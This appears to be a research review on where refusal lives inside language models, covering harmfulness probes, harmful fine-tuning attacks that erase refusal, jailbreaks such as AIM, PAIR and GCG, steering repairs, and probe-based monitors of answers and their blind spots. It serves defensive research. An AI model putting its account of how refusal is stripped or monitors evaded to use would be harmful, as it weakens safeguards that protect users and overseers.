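Zhao and colleagues found support for this in 2025. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests left their internal harmfulness signal largely unchanged. The researchers used this signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. On harmful requests disguised with persuasive arguments, it was 75% accurate with the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier.

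Two studies from October 2026 are less encouraging. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to six newer chat models and applied them again after an attack of the same kind as EHA. The probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, with AUCs from 0.75 to 0.995. But a classifier that used only word counts reached an AUC of about 0.84. The requests were also almost as easy to separate in the models' pretrained versions, which had no safety training, as in the aligned models. Much of what such probes detect therefore seems to come from the requests' wording and from pretraining.

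The probes' fixed thresholds also often failed. In 49 of 72 tests, they gave an accuracy of 60% or lower, because the attack had moved the scores of all requests, as in the toy example with (−3, 0). Resetting the threshold with harmless requests helped in some cases, but accuracy still ranged from 45% to 97%. A detector based on Leong and colleagues' idea would at least need to be recalibrated after each round of fine-tuning.

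A rotation of the model's internal directions may explain why studies disagree about how much of the harm signal survives fine-tuning. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* reports that harmful fine-tuning turned harmfulness-related directions by an average of 54.4°. The cosine of that angle is 0.58, so a probe built before the attack could still detect part of the signal but give quite different scores.

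*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested such detectors on 15 unattacked models. The detectors were nearly perfect on requests similar to the training data. When harmful requests were reworded to look harmless and harmless ones to look harmful, Latent Guard's AUC was 0.65, below the 0.75 of a word-frequency classifier trained on the same examples. Linear probes reached 0.81, about the same as a classifier using text embeddings from a separate, small model.

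Mishra and colleagues also found that detectors did better at the last token before the answer, but mainly because the vectors there reflect the model's own decision to refuse. This effect began 40% to 50% of the way through the layers, or around layers 13 to 16 in a 32-layer model. Leong and colleagues placed their probes at this token, and their recommended layers fall in the same range.

This suggests another explanation for the drop after EHA. The probes in the upper layers may have been detecting the decision to refuse, which the attack had reversed, rather than the recognition of harm. But this doesn't explain the ISA result, since ISA also reversed the decision but left the probes working. Comparing both attacks at the last token of the request itself, where Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness, would help settle the question.

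### Steering an attacked model

The findings also suggest that steering, including methods like the one Leong and colleagues proposed in 2023, may fail on an attacked model. If the model's upper layers overwhelm the refusal signal from lower layers, they may also override a direction that a defender adds in those layers. This was a prediction, because the 2024 paper contains no steering experiment.

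Lee and colleagues' results support part of it. They copied the complete vectors from one layer of the original model into the attacked model at every step of the answer. This restored refusal if the layer was deep enough (around the middle or later in Llama-3.1-8B), even though the attacked layers above it were still in place. The upper layers therefore don't override every signal from earlier layers. But when the researchers restored only the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B, few refusals returned. The result differed in OLMo-2-13B, where a one-direction summary of the copied vectors could work as well as the complete vectors.

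The refusal direction may also change during an attack. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct displaced the directions involved in refusal. A defender who steers with the original model's direction may then be adding one that the attacked model no longer uses in the same way.

Steering has worked better on models whose refusals weakened through benign training. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, wrote the original model's refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$ into the weights of models fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. Their method, SPECTRA, changes a layer's output $\mathbf{h}$ to

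$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,(\mathbf{r}^{\top}\Pi\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{r}$$

where $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the output that is most active on harmful requests. The correction is large if this part already points towards refusal and close to zero if it doesn't, so harmless requests change little.

In a finance version of Gemma-2-9B, compliance with harmful finance requests fell from 71.8% to 7.0%, and wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose by only 1.3 percentage points. The gains were smaller for some versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat. GCG, an automated jailbreak, still succeeded on 43% of requests to the law version, down from 66%.

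These models are easier to repair than deliberately attacked ones. Before the repair, the Llama-2 versions still refused every plainly worded harmful request in the general test. SPECTRA strengthens an existing refusal signal, so it may help little in a layer where an attack has removed most of that signal.

### Whether safety sits in identifiable parameters

If refusal depended on a small, fixed set of parameters, a defender could protect them during fine-tuning. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for such a set. It compared models before and after safety training and ranked MLP neurons by how much their activity had changed. Copying the activity of the top 20,000, about 5% of all neurons, restored over 90% of the safety improvement, while random sets of the same size had no effect. The method found essentially the same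 neurons in repeated trials, and these neurons improved safety on several test sets.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested whether each of four other methods finds the same region when given different safety data. They applied each method to ten datasets and measured overlap by dividing the number of components found in all ten by the number found in at least one. A score of 1 means the ten regions are identical. Most scores were between 0.28 and 0.72, and one was 0.01. The researchers couldn't reproduce the method that selects whole layers well enough to identify a region.

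The overlap shrank further when they removed components that also matter for ordinary requests. With a neuron-based method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, it fell from 0.62 to 0.16. Many of the components identified as important for safety therefore also have general functions, such as understanding the request.

A score of 0.28 is still far above chance, since ten random selections of 1% of a model's parameters would have almost no parameters in common. The results fit a shared core with unclear boundaries better than they fit no safety region at all, and Li and colleagues name a region without precise boundaries as one possibility. They measured only which components the methods selected, not whether different selections have the same effect on refusal.

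Even layers that researchers can reliably locate may be hard to defend. Lee and colleagues froze all layers up to the depth where copying the original vectors had restored refusal, then repeated the attack. At the largest attack size they tested, refusal still fell to nearly zero in all six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the depth at which copied vectors restored refusal moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28. So the layers an attack damages depend partly on which layers it can change, and this is probably also true of Leong and colleagues' layers 18 to 23. Freezing did preserve refusal in Llama-3.1-8B when only about 5% of the training examples were harmful, so it could still protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples.

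## Why refusal depends on the chat template

The chat template puts a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the model's answer. In the 2024 patching experiment, information about harmful words reached the last of these tokens by about layer 14. In their 2025 paper, Leong and colleagues argue that whether a model refuses depends too heavily on these tokens, and that jailbreaks exploit this.

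### What the template contains

The Llama-3 chat template opens with a start-of-text marker and a header naming the user as the speaker. The request comes next, followed by five closing tokens: a marker that ends the user's turn, a three-token header naming the assistant as the next speaker, and a double line break. Gemma-2 has a similar ending but calls the assistant "model". Llama-2 and Mistral have only a short closing marker.

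Attention carries information only to later positions, so only the template's closing tokens can hold information about the request. Leong and colleagues call these tokens the template region.

Leong and colleagues use the term template-anchored safety alignment (TASA) for a model's over-reliance on information gathered in the template region when it decides whether to refuse. TASA concerns what the model reads before it answers. It is easy to confuse with shallow safety alignment, which concerns the first words the model writes and which Qi, Panda and colleagues describe in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024).

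To measure shallowness, Qi, Panda and colleagues compared an aligned model's next-token probabilities with those of its unaligned base version. At answer position $k$, the difference is the KL divergence

$$D_k = \sum_{t} p_{\text{aligned}}(t)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(t)}{p_{\text{base}}(t)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens $t$. Most of the difference fell on the first few tokens. The researchers also found that unaligned models became less harmful if their answer already began with a refusal phrase. Safety training can therefore achieve a lot by changing only the opening.

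*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation. After "I cannot", a model already tends to continue the refusal, so it learns little from the later words of a training example, and training mostly changes how its answers begin. The same tendency can lead it to continue an answer that turns harmful partway through, so the weakness isn't limited to the first words.

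### Evidence from six models

Leong and colleagues tested two Gemma-2 models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, two Llama-3 models and Mistral-7B-Instruct, all with 9 billion parameters or fewer. They paired harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test set with harmless instructions with the same number of tokens.

They first looked at where the attention heads direct their weights at the last template token. For each head and each region $R$ (the request or the template), they computed

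$$\delta_R = \alpha_R^{\text{harmful}} - \alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}$$

where $\alpha_R$ is the total weight on that region, averaged over requests. On harmful requests, many heads moved weight from the request to the template. One head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct focused on "tea" in a harmless request but on the template's "assistant" token when the request was harmful.

The averages fit this account well for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the request lost 0.050 of the attention weight and the template gained 0.045. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the request lost 0.178 but the template gained only 0.025. Nearly all the rest went to the first token of the prompt, which can't contain any information about the request. Heads often attend to that token when they have no useful information to add. Leong and colleagues treat this as a supplement to TASA, but it mainly suggests that many of Llama-2's heads stop attending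 to the request.

Because attention weights show where a head attends but not whether the information matters, the researchers used activation patching. Generating a full answer for every patch would have taken too long, so they scored the last token's final vector with a compliance probe, a difference-in-means direction that points from harmful towards harmless requests. The probe classified held-out requests with 98.7% average accuracy.

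They then ran the model on a harmful request and replaced the value vectors from one region with those from the paired harmless request. Like the earlier recovery score, the normalised indirect effect (NIE) gives the change in the compliance score $m$ as a share of the gap between the two requests:

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{harmful}}}{m_{\text{harmless}} - m_{\text{harmful}}}$$

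Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bomb request scores −4 and the pie request scores 6. If patching the template raises the bomb score to 4, it closes 8 points of the 10-point gap, so the NIE is 80%. If patching the request raises the bomb score only to −3, the NIE is 10%.

Patching the template values in a small number of important heads raised the score substantially, while patching the request values in the same heads did little. In most models, a large gap between the two effects remained even as the researchers patched more heads.

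The researchers fitted the probe to types of request rather than to the models' answers, so its accuracy is limited evidence of how the models will respond. A patch could raise the compliance score without changing what the model writes, so they also checked complete answers. They found that intervening in the template region alone makes models comply with many harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

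Finally, Leong and colleagues connected TASA to jailbreaks. They fitted a harmfulness probe at every layer and template position in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and applied the probes during three kinds of attack. AIM is a fixed role-play prompt, PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request, and AmpleGCG adds a machine-generated string to it. When an attack succeeded, the probes classed fewer vectors as harmful at every template position. When an attack failed, the harmfulness signal started low but rose sharply in the middle layers at the last few positions, to about the level of a plainly worded harmful request.

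This is a correlation. The probes may have partly detected the model's decision, which is the problem Mishra and colleagues found with such detectors. A weak signal could cause the decision to comply or result from it.

### Over-reliance or ordinary routing?

Information about the request has to reach the last template token before it can affect the first word of the answer, so a strong signal in the template region is not a fault in itself. The last token could get this information directly from the request, but the patching results suggest that it mostly gets it from a summary in the other template tokens.

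The experiment's design somewhat exaggerates the contrast. When the researchers patched the request values, the template values still came from the original harmful request. Any summary of the harm already stored at the template tokens stayed in place, so the patch would have had little effect even in a model that routes information sensibly.

A small experiment in the paper's appendix also points towards ordinary routing. Leong and colleagues put a quotation mark after "How to make a bomb" and traced the signal through Gemma-2-2B. The quotation mark carried harmfulness information in the middle layers, much as the template tokens do. They interpret the quotation mark as an extension of the template region and cite earlier work in which models stored information at punctuation marks. But if any neutral token after the request can carry this information, the model may be summarising the request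 at the first suitable token.

The paper doesn't test whether the template also dominates decisions unrelated to safety. For example, the researchers could have patched the same regions to see which one determines the language of the answer. If the template dominated there too, the finding would be about how chat models process requests in general.

Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence for over-reliance. They compared the last token of the request with the last token of the template, and found the harmfulness signal mainly at the first and the refusal signal mainly at the second. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal without greatly changing the harmfulness signal, so the model complied with requests it still represented as harmful. They also found that models refuse much less often without the closing template tokens, even though the request is unchanged.

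Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that the assistant header is unusually useful for detecting harmful conversations, even in the middle of an answer. They inserted header tokens into partly written answers and trained linear probes on the resulting vectors. The probes distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy in models from several families, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Probes on the last ordinary word of the same answers did consistently worse. The word "assistant" was among the best tokens to insert, while a plain line break was much less effective. This difference between neutral tokens supports Leong and colleagues' view that the template has a special role.

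The same experiment shows a limit of the TASA explanation. The vectors of harmful and harmless conversations overlapped immediately after the prompt and separated only as the answer grew longer. The harmful conversations came from a jailbreak dataset, so many of the requests were disguised. If a model hasn't detected the harm by the time it starts to answer, reducing its reliance on the template won't help.

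The template's boundary between user and assistant also matters in newer models. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) found that across 32 open models, misleading text did far more damage on the assistant's side than on the user's, though GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were barely affected.

There is strong evidence that the decision to refuse passes through the template region. Over-reliance on this region plausibly describes jailbreaks where the model still recognizes harm, but probably not those that prevent it from doing so.

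### A defence that monitors the answer

If the safety check takes place mainly before the answer, one remedy is to keep checking while the model writes. Leong and colleagues found that harmfulness probes from the template region, especially those from the middle layers, could also identify harmful answers. Their defence applies one of these probes to each new token:

$$\mathbf{x}_i \leftarrow \begin{cases}\mathbf{x}_i + \alpha\,\mathbf{d} & \text{if } \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\mathbf{d} > \lambda\\ \mathbf{x}_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

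Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the residual stream of token $i$ at a chosen layer, $\mathbf{d}$ is the harmfulness direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The threshold $\lambda$ is halfway between the average scores of harmful and harmless answers.

With the earlier toy direction (4, 0), $\lambda = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.7$, a token with the vector (1, 5) scores 4, so the method changes it to (3.8, 5). A token with (0.25, 5) scores only 1 and stays as it is. The direction represents the model's recognition of harm, so strengthening it tends to trigger a refusal.

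The researchers tested the defence on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests they had not used to build the probes. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Attack | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | AIM | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| | AmpleGCG | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| | PAIR | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

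These are large reductions for such a simple method, but the test covers only two of the six models. The researchers also chose the probe and threshold using harmful answers from PAIR and AmpleGCG. Only AIM was new to the defence, and it never succeeded against Llama-3-8B even without the defence, so the evidence that the defence works on an unfamiliar attack comes from one attack on one model.

Leong and colleagues did not measure how often the defence makes a model refuse harmless requests, or whether it makes ordinary answers worse. A method that refused everything would score 0% throughout the table. They also did not test attackers who know about the probe and try to keep the answer's score below the threshold. They describe the method as a proof of concept and acknowledge that it leaves the learned shortcut in the model. They do not claim that every aligned model has a serious TASA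 problem.

Zhang and colleagues tested a related defence more thoroughly. The defence regularly inserts header tokens into a temporary copy of the answer, applies a probe to them, and stops the answer if the probe detects harm. On Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the average success rate of four jailbreaks from over 50% to 2%. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless requests with alarming words, and at most 1.8% on each of seven general benchmarks. Even after the models were fine-tuned on harmful data, it stopped about 90% of harmful answers on Gemma-2 and nearly all on Llama-2.

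A probe based on the template can therefore be precise enough for practical use, though Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on about 600,000 examples. Their method also stops the answer instead of steering it, so Leong and colleagues' version may not have the same low rate of false alarms.

Both defences leave the model's weights unchanged. *HARC* instead proposes a fine-tuning method to fix the problem by linking the harmfulness and refusal directions at positions in both the prompt and the answer. Its abstract reports improved safety without a loss of general capabilities.

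### Templates and safety after fine-tuning

Before the TASA paper, other researchers had found that a model's safety depends on its template. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 400 harmful requests in several formats. Two of the formats differed only in the markers around the user's turn. The original model gave fully harmful answers to 16.25% of the requests without the markers and to 4.75% with them.

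The researchers then fine-tuned the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with no harmful content. They varied whether the template included Llama-2's safety prompt, a paragraph of safety instructions placed before the request.

| Template in fine-tuning | Template in use | Harmful answers | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | With safety prompt | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| With safety prompt | With safety prompt | 18.1% | 33.5% |
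| Without safety prompt | Without safety prompt | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| Without safety prompt | With safety prompt | 1.1% | 30.0% |

Using the safety prompt in both fine-tuning and testing gave a less safe model than leaving it out of both. Fine-tuning without the prompt and adding it for testing worked best, and kept most of the gain in maths. Lyu and colleagues call this "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". A likely reason is that the model learns to solve maths problems whenever the training template appears, which partly overwrites the cautious behaviour it had learned for that template.

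These results show that refusal depends on the format of the prompt, but they don't isolate the template region. The safety prompt comes before the request, and the markers in the first experiment come both before and after the request.

### A second template in reasoning models

A reasoning model ends its chain of thought with a fixed marker, so it has a second set of template tokens just before the answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues found that the refusal score drops suddenly at these tokens.

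The tokens themselves can't be the whole cause, because harmless requests end with the same marker and show no such drop. The drop was larger in deeper layers. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop shrank and the models refused more often. Safer models such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking had little or no drop, and their refusal scores sometimes rose at the end.

In the TASA paper's chat models, the information that leads to refusal accumulates at the template tokens, but in the less safe reasoning models, some attention heads counteract refusal through these tokens.

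The team interprets a high probe score during the reasoning as an intention to refuse, but the probe's training doesn't quite justify this. They trained it on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so a high score may mean only that the model has recognised a harmful topic. They also trained it on the final token alone, then applied it to the whole chain of thought. Their experiment that restored refusal by disabling a few attention heads is stronger evidence, since it doesn't depend on what the earlier scores mean.

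The researchers used the drop in refusal score to choose training data for a repair. They measured it for each example by subtracting the final score from the highest score during the reasoning, then fine-tuned on the 700 examples with the largest drops out of about 40,000. They compared this with training on the full set and on examples chosen by a safety classifier. The table gives attack success rates for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

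| Training examples | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5,600 chosen by a classifier | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 with the largest drop | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Training on the 700 examples produced most of the improvement and reduced general ability slightly less than training on the full set did. The 8B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 42.7% to 41.7% with the 700 examples and to 40.7% with the full set. But the researchers didn't test 700 randomly chosen examples, so it's unclear whether the selection method matters or whether these models need only a little safety training of any kind.

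The more recent *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that refusal collapses as the chain of thought begins, and proposes inserting a learned vector there to restore it. This improved safety on harmful requests but helped less against some stronger attacks, possibly because those attacks interfere with the model's recognition of harm. Both papers find that reasoning models can recognise a harmful request and still fail to refuse it, but they differ on where the failure occurs. The location may vary between models, as it did for the drop at the end of the reasoning.
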